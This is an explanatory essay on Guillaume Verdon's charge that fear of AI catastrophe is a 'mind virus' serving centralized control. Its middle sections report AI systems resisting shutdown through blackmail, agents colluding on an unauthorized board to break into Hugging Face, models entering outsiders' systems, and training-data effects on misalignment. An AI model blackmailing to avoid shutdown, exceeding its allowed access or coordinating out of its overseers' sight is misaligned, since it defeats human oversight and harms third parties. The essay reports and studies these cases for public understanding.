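# Guillaume Verdon's claim that AI doomerism is a "mind virus" that justifies centralized control

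## What did Verdon say, and when?

Guillaume Verdon is a Canadian physicist and entrepreneur who, under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, co-founded a pro-technology movement called effective accelerationism. He believes that fear of an AI catastrophe is a "mind virus", and that governments and large AI companies can use this fear to take control of the technology. People often summarize these two views as the claim that AI doomerism is a mind virus that justifies centralized control. "Doomerism" is Verdon's dismissive word for the view that such a catastrophe is likely enough to justify restraint, and he calls people who hold this view doomers. "Safety advocate" is a neutral term for someone who argues for measures against severe AI risks. Centralized control means that a few companies, one government or a world authority decide who may build or use powerful AI.

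Verdon comes from Montreal and trained in theoretical physics before moving into quantum machine learning, the attempt to run AI methods on quantum computers. He worked in that field at Google, where he helped create the TensorFlow Quantum software. He opened the Beff Jezos account while working at Google's parent company, Alphabet. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he had come to feel that guarding his speech was also narrowing his thoughts. In 2022 he co-founded Extropic, which gives him a commercial stake in how freely the AI industry may grow. The company designs chips that run AI using random fluctuations caused by heat, which conventional computers try to suppress. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that he ran the account, partly by comparing recordings of his voice. Extropic announced $14.1 million in early funding the same month.

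### Effective accelerationism

Verdon and three other pseudonymous authors set out effective accelerationism (e/acc) in a newsletter in May 2022, after long late-night audio chats on Twitter. Investors including Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan later added the label to their profiles. The movement treats growth as the measure of good, and Verdon grounds this in thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. He starts from physicist Jeremy England's theory of how life began. According to Verdon, arrangements of matter that capture more usable energy and shed more heat become exponentially more likely over time. Living things are arrangements of this kind, and Verdon extends the idea to companies, markets and civilizations. He argues that a civilization that keeps growing is following this physical tendency, and that one that stops growing eventually dies out.

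Verdon measures civilizations on the Kardashev scale, which ranks them logarithmically by how much energy they use. A Type I civilization uses as much power as all the sunlight that reaches its planet, and a Type II civilization uses as much as its star puts out. He therefore wants more energy (starting with nuclear fission), a larger population and economy, travel between planets and stars, and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks.

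The name is a jab at effective altruism, or EA, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists rank AI among the gravest dangers humanity faces. Verdon objects to their ethics because they count pleasure and suffering. He thinks this measure would reward drugs or endless scrolling on TikTok, and he considers energy objective and hard to game. That is a narrow picture of effective altruism, and he told the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast Manifold in 2026 that he did not know whether all its members think this way. He also objects to their influence over AI companies, which matters more for what he says about control.

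### The vocabulary

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual worry is that people will build systems more capable than themselves, fail to give those systems the goals they intended, and be unable to correct the mistake. This worry extends well beyond effective altruism. When Fridman interviewed Verdon, he brought up a 2023 paper on managing AI risk by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others. Hinton and Bengio helped lay the foundations of today's AI.

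A meme, in Verdon's sense, is any idea that people copy from one another, as they do a tune or a slogan. The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word in 1976 by analogy with the gene. Verdon calls a meme's ability to spread its memetic fitness. Calling an idea a mind virus adds the accusation that it is common because it spreads well, whether or not it is true or good for the people who hold it. Verdon does not object to contagion itself. He and his co-founders described e/acc as a "memetic optimism virus", and he told Fridman that he had set out to engineer viral optimism as a counterweight.

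Hyperstition is a term from the circle around the philosopher Nick Land, an intellectual ancestor of e/acc. It means a belief that helps to bring about what it describes. In a bank run, for example, depositors who expect the bank to fail withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Verdon thinks both pessimism and optimism about technology work this way. But if believing in an AI catastrophe can help to cause one, he has to concede that a catastrophe is possible.

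### From a Twitter chat to a Berkeley conference

Verdon was already using the phrase "mind virus" on 12 March 2023, when he was still anonymous. He and his e/acc co-founder, known only as bayeslord, were talking with the musician Grimes on a Twitter Space, a live audio broadcast. Grimes described herself as anti-doomer, but she asked them to go easier on Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. She also thought their talk of an AI train that nobody could stop was backfiring, because it frightened people into lobbying for the regulation that e/acc opposed.

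Verdon declined to tone it down. According to a listener's rough transcript, diyhpl.us' *grimes v. e/acc* (2023), he said that "the EA or doomer mind virus" did more damage than people liked to admit, and that some members of that community had become depressed or suicidal. Later in the same answer, he said that "totalitarian oligopolists" wanted to co-opt a well-meaning safety movement "to argue for regulatory capture", in which firms shape the rules that govern them to keep out competitors. The transcript may not be word for word, but the order of the argument is clear and both parts of the claim are there.

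Later in the same chat, he said that without a viral counter-movement the public would have "no immunity" to the idea and would over-regulate. From the start, he also used "mindvirus" for something different, the guilt that he thought large technology companies instilled in their own engineers.

The better-known source is episode 407 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, published on 29 December 2023, four weeks after Forbes named him. The two halves of the claim appear separately in it. About an hour and 54 minutes in, Verdon said that "parasitic ideologies" had filled a vacuum of spirituality and culture. Elon Musk calls it the mind virus, he said, and "we call it the decel mind virus complex". "Decel", short for decelerationist, is e/acc slang for anyone who wants technology slowed, and Verdon explained the phrase as the overall pattern that many such ideologies share. He did not mention AI risk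 in that answer. Earlier in the interview, however, he had grouped the wish to slow AI with the degrowth movement, which wants rich economies to shrink, and with the German greens who campaigned against nuclear power, so fear of AI is one of several ideologies in the complex.

Verdon made the remark about control roughly 19 minutes later. Fridman asked how much AI safety mattered to him, then suggested that Verdon resisted it because people mostly raise it to gain centralized control. Verdon agreed, saying that "safety is just the perfect cover for centralization of power". He added that he was warning that the safety effort could become corrupt, not claiming that it already was. Neither man used the words "mind virus" in this exchange.

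Anyone who cites the Fridman interview for the one-sentence version is therefore combining Verdon's answers to two different questions. The result is a fair paraphrase. About 25 minutes into the interview, Verdon said that the doomer mindset was "maybe instrumental" to regulatory capture, and near the end he said that instilling fear is a great way to get people to give up control to government. He had also made the whole argument in a single statement to Grimes nine months earlier. But the paraphrase drops his hedges, "maybe" and "not now", and narrows a phrase that covered far more than AI.

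Five weeks after the Fridman episode, on 3 February 2024, the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk published a three-hour debate between Verdon and Connor Leahy, an AI safety advocate. Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, a group that built open-weight models (AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), and then founded the safety company Conjecture, which he led until 2026. According to the Modern CTO Podcast, he is now US director of ControlAI, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The episode notes for MLST's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024) list the dangers of over-legislation and centralized control among Verdon's themes, and the chapter on institutions and regulation runs for more than half an hour. Verdon also defended his wider position, on questions ranging from whether society should ban any technology to whether growth is valuable in itself.

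The debate also raises the question of how literally to take Verdon. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of e/acc, wrote in *on the debate between jezos and leahy* that Verdon was fairly reasonable in the debate, someone he could imagine working with, and that the caustic Twitter character was absent but returned online afterwards. Verdon told Manifold that he had built Beff Jezos as an "instrumental character" and had deliberately taken the position opposite to prevailing opinion, because the platform rewarded extremes and nuanced posts got few views. However, he also used "mind virus" in long spoken conversations, where he had time to qualify it, and was still using it under his own name in 2026, which suggests that the phrase isn't just part of the character.

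That most recent statement comes from a mid-2026 episode of *Manifold* titled *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*. Hsu, a professor at Michigan State University, recorded it at Manifest, a conference in Berkeley, California, that draws many safety advocates, for the documentary *Machine God*. Toward the end of his questions, he asked Verdon to advise an imaginary young man with a good technical education who has spent time with safety advocates and is now too frightened of AI to function well. Verdon told him to find work that moves civilization up the Kardashev scale and not to let doomerism tear him down. "I think it's a hyperstitious mind virus," he said, adding that pessimists get pessimistic outcomes.

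This is blunter than the Fridman version. Verdon now targets doomerism itself rather than every ideology of slowing down, and with the adjective he also claims that the fear helps to bring about what is feared. He again made the charge about control in another part of the conversation, where he said that doomers want to "kill variance", meaning to shut down the range of possible futures, so that they can feel in control. He also spoke of a suspicious correlation between regulatory capture and doomer arguments for merging the state with the AI labs.

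He was milder about the doomers themselves. When Hsu remarked that most of them mean well, Verdon agreed that most do, but suggested that the trouble lay with "their bosses or their boss's boss", who exploit other people's good intentions to gather power. He also said he used to favor pure decentralization and now saw a need for some balance, though he still thought no regulation of AI was best for the time being.

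### Two claims in one sentence

The sentence that people attribute to Verdon contains two propositions, which need separate names because they need separate evidence.

Verdon's contagion claim is that people come to fear an AI catastrophe mainly because the idea spreads easily, and much less because the evidence supports it. His talk of hyperstition is also part of this claim, and describes the harm he thinks the idea does once it has spread.

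The pretext claim is that governments and large AI companies invoke the danger to bring AI under centralized control, or will do so if nobody stops them. The word "justifies" is ambiguous here. Verdon means that the danger serves as an excuse, but some safety advocates think it really does warrant a degree of central control, and they could accept the second half of the sentence as it stands.

Either claim could be true without the other. Even if the fear spreads purely by contagion, it might not shift power, because those who catch it might just despair. Verdon described to Grimes people who want to move to the mountains and wait for the end. And even if the fear is well founded and everyone who holds it got there by patient reasoning, an incumbent company could still use it to win a licensing rule that no start-up can afford to meet. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, governments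 used a real threat to justify surveillance that reached far beyond terrorists.

The pretext claim also does not require the believers to be acting in bad faith. In both the 2023 and the 2026 versions, Verdon allowed that many of them are sincere and attributed the opportunism to people higher up. Showing that a particular safety advocate is honest therefore does little to refute him, just as showing that a particular company stands to gain from a safety law does little to show that the danger is imaginary. Testing the contagion claim requires examining how people arrive at the belief and whether evidence changes their minds. Testing the pretext claim requires examining laws, companies and computing power, and who ended up with more say over AI after people acted on the fear.

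## Is fear of AI catastrophe a mind virus?

The main source for the concept of a mind virus is Dawkins's essay about religion, *Viruses of the Mind* (1991). Dawkins argued that a virus thrives wherever something copies information accurately and follows the instructions in it, as cells do with DNA and computers do with programs. He thought that human brains, especially children's, do both well enough to host parasitic ideas. He listed the symptoms in the style of a medical textbook. The patient is convinced of something without evidence, takes pride in believing without evidence, is hostile to rival beliefs, and usually shares his parents' faith.

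Dawkins did not think that every popular idea is a virus. Good software spreads because people try it and recommend it, whereas a computer virus spreads because it contains an instruction to copy itself. The difference lies in why people accept an idea, and the speed at which it spreads doesn't show that, since a sound scientific theory can also sweep through a profession. Even an idea that people pass on without checking may be true, as with a tsunami warning on a beach. In *Dawkins and Incurable Mind Viruses?*, the philosopher Percival argued that Dawkins underrated how much truth and logic affect which theories survive. He added that Dawkins's own view could just as well be called a mind virus.

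### Contagion on both sides

Verdon's evidence that AI doomerism is contagious is mostly about its reach. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that around the end of 2021 pessimism about the future was spreading virally because algorithms amplified it. Research on news headlines partly supports him. The website Upworthy used to show randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same story to see which drew more clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analyzed about 105,000 of these variations, which had produced 5.7 million clicks from 370 million views. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%. But when specific emotions were analyzed separately, sad words raised the click rate and fearful words slightly lowered it. The study measured only clicks, so it doesn't show whether the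 headlines affected anyone's beliefs.

Verdon's own "optimism virus" relied on careful packaging. He told Fridman that e/acc had been engineering "high memetic fitness packets of information", and that it had hidden serious claims inside jokes because people look undignified arguing with a cartoon frog. Safety advocates shape their messages too. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team on a well-known test in which an AI model resorted to blackmail. The researcher said the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", particularly policymakers. If careful packaging discredits a belief, it discredits e/acc's optimism as well as the fear of AI catastrophe.

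A better test is whether believers respond to argument. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had people who were worried about AI and people who were skeptical work through each other's reasons. It published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Neither group moved far, and the organizers attributed much of the remaining gap to differences in worldview. This resistance to argument fits Dawkins's list of symptoms, but the skeptics were at least as resistant as the worried group.

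### Frightened forecasters and weak links

Verdon also argues that people who predict catastrophe are bad at forecasting. Safety advocates and their critics often cite their p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. Verdon refuses to give one and calls the calculation "very sloppy". He told Fridman that a proper estimate would have to weigh every possible future, and that the human brain does not imagine futures without bias. He argued that evolution favored ancestors who dwelt on threats, so anxious people imagine disaster all day and mistake this for a fair sample of what could happen.

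Verdon is right that the figures are rough. In the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise, the two groups' final median estimates differed by a factor of more than 150. His evolutionary explanation is weaker. Skeptics inherited the same instinct to look for threats as everyone else, and Verdon offered no data showing that people who worry about AI are unusually neurotic. Bias can also favor optimism, since an entrepreneur who raises money to build AI chips has a financial reason to imagine futures in which AI goes well. A forecaster who discovers a bias should adjust the estimate, and the remaining risk may still be worth acting on.

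Verdon's most useful challenge is to ask doomers to lay out the chain of events that leads to extinction and put a probability on each step. Very often, he says, one of the steps is physically impossible or highly unlikely. Elsewhere in the interview, he gave the example of an AI that reaches human level and suddenly works out how to manipulate matter at the nanoscale and assemble tiny robots. He has spent nearly a decade applying AI to the engineering of matter, and he thinks learning to do this would take a great many samples from nature or from costly simulations.

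A story about AI catastrophe can sound convincing at every step and still be improbable. Suppose that a catastrophe requires five steps, and that each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If one of the steps has only a 1% chance, the total falls to about 0.4%.

However, this calculation covers only one route to catastrophe. If there are four independent routes, each with a 5% chance, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81.5%. That leaves an 18.5% chance that at least one occurs. If Verdon proved that the nanorobot route was impossible, the figure would only drop to about 14%. But real scenarios tend not to be independent, because they share premises, such as AI becoming far more capable than people. A false shared premise rules out several routes at once, so the true figure is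 lower than this calculation suggests.

At least one safety advocate has done what Verdon asks. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), broke the argument into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

- By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act with great skill (65%).
- People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
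- Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use (40%).
- Some of the unsafe ones seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
- The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control (40%).
- This loss amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. None of the steps is physically impossible, and he gives the two least likely 40% each. Because he published a number for each step, readers can dispute any of them.

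Verdon's last objection to such estimates is that small uncertainties grow exponentially in a chaotic system, so forecasts soon become worthless. He says that anyone who could really predict civilization's future would be rich from trading stocks. However, a trader who correctly bet on extinction would be unable to collect the winnings. Verdon then immediately makes his own forecast, that the laws of physics favor systems that grow, and concludes that we should accelerate.

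Verdon defends his claim about growth as statistical, like physicists' predictions of the pressure of a gas, which are very accurate even though nobody can track a single molecule. Safety advocates can use the same defense. A beginner playing a chess champion cannot predict the champion's moves, but can predict the result. And even if physics does favor growth, it doesn't determine who or what will grow. Fridman raised an argument by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, that natural selection may favor AIs over humans. Verdon replied with a reasonable hope that does not follow from thermodynamics. He said that the market breeds AI to be useful to us, much as people bred wolves into dogs, and that it was "not clear" to him that AI alone would beat humans and AI together.

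Verdon is also inconsistent. About two minutes after saying that nobody could estimate the odds of AI catastrophe, he told Fridman that tyranny through concentrated AI power had a "much higher likelihood" than the doomers' scenarios. He can't support that comparison if the future is too chaotic to estimate those odds.

### Can warnings make AI misbehave?

When Verdon calls doom "hyperstitious", he usually means that people who expect a worse future stop working toward a better one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a prominent voice on AI risk, partly agrees. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes him describing the idea that doom is inevitable as "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". But Amodei is criticizing fatalism, and people who campaign for safety measures presumably think those measures could work.

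Since 2025, researchers have been testing a more literal version of the "mind virus" idea. Language models learn from internet text, and much of the text about AI describes machines that turn on their makers. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025) that a model that learns to predict essays about AI with bad goals becomes more likely to adopt bad goals. Researchers call an AI misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers did not intend.

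*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test so far. It compared four versions of a small language model that differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well. Each model then answered thousands of questions that placed it in a tense situation and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The invented documents covered some of these situations but not others. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

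| What the model read | Matched questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

These results give Verdon some support. Removing talk about AI made the models better behaved, so the talk was doing some harm. But the filter caught everything from HAL 9000 to technical papers, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the harm came from safety advocates. Adding stories of bad AI had a small effect on the matched questions and none on the others. Even the worst result was close to the 50% a model would get by guessing. After the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the model trained on the extra bad stories throughout its earlier training did better than the one trained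 on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away, although they found a lasting increase in bad behavior in some versions that received the stories late in training.

The stories about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, and it survived the further training. This is the optimistic half of hyperstition, and a group called Hyperstition supplied some of the stories for related experiments. It differs somewhat from Verdon's optimism, because in many of the documents an AI considers a harmful act, such as deceiving its overseers, and decides against it. Writing them required a detailed list of ways AI might go wrong, which came from safety writing. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones, and they were tested on choosing between two written answers, which is very different from acting in the world.

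In a fictional test scenario, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, attributes the behavior largely to the text the model was first trained on, which later training had failed to correct for. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), the company's researchers thought the model had most likely picked up the behavior from science fiction. When they trained a model on documents about Claude's intended character and stories of admirable AI, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. This doesn't prove their explanation, since the added training could have reduced the blackmail whatever its cause.

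Critics told the AI Futures Project, a group of safety advocates, that publishing scenarios like its *AI 2027*, in which AI may wipe out humanity, could make them happen. The group replied in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that later training shapes a model far more than the text it is first trained on. It cites a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude on fake articles that described it as a habitual cheat. Claude cheated more, but most of the effect vanished once the researchers trained it on how to behave. The group also calls any single essay "a drop in the ocean" and says AI companies should clean their data if the problem proves serious.

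A more recent experiment supports the point about later training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes models that were trained on a large body of documents about a charter of fair-trading rules, then asked to assign ships to trade routes. When the charter conflicted with profit, the models followed it 90% of the time. This fell to 13% when the researchers altered just 2% of the later training examples to favor profit. The documents had nothing to do with doom, but the result shows that a small change in later training can override what a model learned from earlier documents. The finding isn't wholly comforting, because the altered model still endorsed the charter in conversation while ignoring it in practice.

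In one clear case, safety research affected the behavior of a real product. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes how, during training, Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's own published experiments, and the company had to train this behavior out. Even so, Turner wrote in a note added to his post that AI pessimists should keep sharing their opinions, and that the problem should be addressed in how AI is trained.

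Yudkowsky's influence on the AI industry is a stronger example of hyperstition than any of these experiments. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence. By Altman's account, Yudkowsky's writing got many people interested in the subject, helped DeepMind find funding, and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Not all safety advocates deny this. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* lists Altman's post as a possible case, alongside *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay on superintelligence that may have encouraged the race to build it. But this example is also awkward for Verdon, who says that fear leads to stagnation, because here it helped launch the companies that have pushed AI forward fastest. He can count that as harm only if he thinks they are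 building something dangerous.

### From the Terminator to the break-ins of 2026

In 2023 Verdon told Fridman that doomers rely on "Sci-Fi based priors", and gave the Terminator films as his example. A prior is the probability someone assigns before looking at the evidence. He contrasted this with tyranny, for which there is plenty of historical data. The criticism was fair at the time, because safety advocates had many arguments but few real incidents to point to.

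People who fear an AI catastrophe now have more evidence to cite. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The independent evaluator METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had been communicating on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scored.

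Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its own Claude models between July and September. Its testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet, and they entered outsiders' real systems. One uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

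The incidents give people reason, without any film, to believe that AI agents will cross boundaries in pursuit of a goal and that large numbers of them will coordinate in ways their developers did not plan. They also complicate Verdon's view that the market will select for reliable AI, because these agents did their damage during testing, before customers could reject them. In Carlsmith's chain of argument, the break-ins are evidence that safe systems are hard to build and that unsafe ones sometimes take access nobody gave them.

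The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. The damage was far below the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth step, and people could still investigate and respond. The tests also involved hacking from the start, and in Anthropic's cases human error made the break-ins possible. Anthropic had written in May that models were not yet capable enough for failures such as blackmail to be catastrophic. To get from a break-in to the permanent loss of human control, AI systems would have to keep their access while people tried to remove it, and gather enough power that nobody could reverse the outcome. The case for those later steps still rests on argument rather than observed events.

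## Why does Verdon expect AI safety to centralize power, and how do safety advocates answer?

Verdon's case against AI safety measures would apply even if the danger were real. He thinks anyone strong enough to prevent an AI catastrophe could also rule everyone else, and that somebody eventually would. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that one of the biggest existential risks was AI power in the hands of a very few, especially if governments shared it with the companies that control the flow of information.

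### From safety to monopoly

Verdon's argument starts with the kind of people who seek power. On Manifold, he compared them to parasites that trick the body's immune system. In his analogy, a society's immune system is its habit of helping people in need and shaming the selfish, and power seekers exploit it by persuading everyone that the moral thing to do is to hand over money and rights. So he believes that most doomers mean well but still expects a bad result. He imagines sincere people founding a lab for the sake of safety, building the most powerful AI in the world, and then being pushed aside by someone less scrupulous. He considers Amodei a good person but worries about who might take Anthropic from him.

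Verdon then borrows an idea from quantum computing. Stray heat or radiation easily corrupts quantum bits, so engineers spread each piece of information across many of them. If a few go wrong, the rest contain enough information to repair the damage. Verdon thinks institutions need the same protection because people "can get corrupted, they can get bought out". His example was OpenAI, where the board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and he returned within days. Verdon said a couple of board members had had enough power to bring down the whole organization.

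A simple error-correcting code for ordinary computers shows why spreading information across copies helps. Suppose a computer stores three copies of a bit and uses the majority value, and each copy has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single copy.

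Verdon also argues that the demand for safety has no end. However safe a system is, someone can ask for "another nine", moving from 99.99% to 99.999%, and each request justifies more surveillance. Large AI companies want rules that keep out competitors, and officials want control of a powerful technology. He fears that these companies and officials will form a "government backed AI cartel" with a monopoly that nobody else can challenge, so he proposes a "separation of AI and state".

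The point about nines is weaker than it sounds, because each extra nine removes less risk. Going from 99% to 99.9% removes 0.9 percentage points, and the next nine removes only 0.09. Regulators of aircraft or medicines face the same diminishing returns and stop well short of certainty. But Verdon's worry is more reasonable when the possible loss is human extinction, because a safety advocate who counts every future generation among the victims may think that even a tiny reduction in risk justifies giving up a great deal of freedom.

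The analogy with error correction has a more serious flaw. Keeping three copies of a bit works because an error in one copy leaves the others unharmed. But if AI became powerful enough for one group to cause a global catastrophe, adding more groups would increase the risk. With 1,000 such groups, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Verdon described a similar limit when he explained quantum computers to Fridman, saying that adding quantum bits creates more errors than it removes unless each bit is good enough.

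### Bostrom's panopticon

Verdon told Fridman that AI safety proponents "have proposed having a global panopticon". A panopticon is a prison designed so that a guard can watch any inmate at any time. Verdon didn't name anyone, but the most likely source is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, but Bostrom thinks this may be partly luck. He asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from some glass, a piece of metal and a battery.

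Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, police cannot reliably stop small groups from doing something forbidden, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and some people would cause destruction even if it badly harmed them too. His most general remedies are therefore extremely effective policing and effective global governance. To show what the policing might involve, he describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI screens the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious.

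Bostrom said that the possibility of a black ball is a considerable reason to want mass surveillance and world government, and a stronger one the likelier the hypothesis is. But he did not call for anyone to build such a system or claim to know that the hypothesis was true. He also warned that the surveillance could help despots put down rebellions, and that a world government would create a single point of failure, which is Verdon's own objection. Verdon exaggerates when he says "proposed", but he's right that an influential thinker treated mass surveillance as something that might be worth accepting despite its dangers.

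### Does control require a world government?

The 2026 version of the argument goes further, and Hsu supplied most of its reasoning. He said that if Singapore stays out of an agreement and keeps building AI, Singapore wins, so controlling AI requires a world government. That government would decide which AIs anyone could build, and its leaders could control the rest of humanity. Verdon agreed, adding that it would have to police "every ounce of compute" and ban whole branches of knowledge. He imagined the government using AI to predict how the public thinks and win its consent for anything, making democracy an illusion. When another interviewer asked about a joint pause by the United States and China, Verdon said neither would really stop.

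Worldwide limits on AI don't necessarily require a world government. Treaties and inspections have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without one, although nine countries now have them. Verdon dislikes this comparison because a nuclear weapon only destroys, whereas AI has enormous benefits. Those benefits make an AI treaty harder to keep, because a country that cheats has more to gain.

AI also depends on a narrow supply chain. In 2023 Verdon complained to Fridman that Nvidia dominated AI chips, that TSMC made them in Taiwan, and that ASML built the machines TSMC needed. As long as the most powerful models require huge numbers of these chips, inspectors can monitor data centers without searching people's homes. But this may not last. Extropic is trying to make AI more energy-efficient, and Verdon talks of a 10,000-fold gain. If frontier AI could run on a home computer, enforcing a ban might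 require something close to the surveillance he fears.

### Verdon's alternative

Verdon wants no company or country to get far ahead of the others. He supports open-weight models because they let students and hobbyists work with AI that is not far behind the leaders'. On Manifold he called for a "Second Amendment for AI compute", by analogy with the American right to bear arms, so that governments could not keep the hardware for themselves. He wanted a smaller gap between individuals and institutions, though he didn't think everyone needed a supercomputer.

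Verdon relies on liability and the market to make AI safe. He told Fridman that whoever deploys an AI system should answer for the harm it does. Businesses would then avoid unreliable AI, and the market would reward developers who make it safe. This is closer to the safety advocates' position than his rhetoric suggests. When Fridman read him four recommendations from the paper by Hinton, Bengio and others, Verdon had already endorsed one of them, liability. He also expected independent auditors to appear, because customers would want proof that a product was reliable. He objected to reserving a fixed share of research spending for safety, and said that companies would spend whatever reliability required.

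Liability works best when the damage is limited and the culprit can pay. No court could make a company compensate the world for a catastrophe, and victims may never find out who misused a model that anyone can download. Customers can also be happy with a product that harms other people, so market pressure alone won't always make it safer.

On Manifold, Verdon endorsed a balance between centralization and decentralization, but one that would leave little power at the center. He argued that because little information reaches the top of a large system, the top should issue only a few simple instructions. He compared good central policy to the Federal Reserve setting a single interest rate. He could imagine some AI regulation on this model once people understood the technology better.

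### The debate with Leahy

Leahy's debate with Verdon on MLST began with whether society should ban any technology at all. Verdon avoided a direct answer for some time but eventually accepted that some bans might be right, according to *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, a viewer's running notes on LessWrong. This concession was important because somebody has to enforce a ban, so the remaining disagreement was about which technologies to restrict, and when.

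They then discussed leaded gasoline for about eight minutes, a difficult case for anyone who trusts the market to select safe products. Lead made engines run better, which suited drivers and oil companies, but everyone nearby breathed the fumes, and the lead damaged children's brains. Governments had to force leaded gasoline off the market, and the last country to sell it for cars didn't stop until 2021.

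Leahy then raised false vacuum collapse, a hypothetical physical event that would destroy everything it reached, and asked what people should do if someone learned how to trigger it. Verdon responded by asking what would happen if there were dangerous aliens. The LessWrong note-taker was exasperated and wanted them to discuss AI, but a commenter replied that this was the central disagreement, because Leahy was asking about Bostrom's black ball.

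Later, Leahy demanded to know whether the blueprints for the F-16 fighter jet should be public. When pressed, he said he was only probing Verdon's intuitions, and then asked whether people should be free to publish an AI that could design an F-16. The notes record no clear answer. Leahy later explained that he asks questions like this because there is no point in arguing about whether an AI is dangerous with someone who would publish it even after accepting that it was. The comparison understates his case, because the plans for a jet are of little use without an aerospace industry, while an open-weight model is ready to run and its developer can't recall it.

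Leahy said his main reason for worrying was that a civilization that keeps "randomly rolling the dice" with new technology, without eliminating the deadly outcomes, will eventually get one. If every roll carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of surviving 100 rolls is about 37%, and of surviving 500, under 1%.

This holds only if the risk per roll doesn't shrink fast enough. If the first roll carried a 1% risk and each later roll carried half the risk of the one before, the total would stay below 2% no matter how many rolls followed. Verdon can therefore reply that progress makes civilization safer. On Manifold he gave the example of an asteroid that an advanced society could deflect but a stagnant one could not.

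They also disagreed about timing. Verdon said that improving institutions and policy was worthwhile, but that it was "far too early" to do so for AI. Leahy asked how anyone would know when the time had come, and Verdon could say only that it hadn't yet. Leahy shouted that Verdon didn't have a plan. He was rude, but right that Verdon needs one, because anyone who intends to restrict AI once it becomes dangerous has to say what would count as dangerous and who could act before it was too late.

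Leahy's position is also incomplete. He said he did not trust existing institutions with very powerful technology, but thought people could build better ones. Any institution strong enough to stop a dangerous technology would also attract the power-seekers Verdon worries about, so Leahy needs to explain how the new ones would resist capture.

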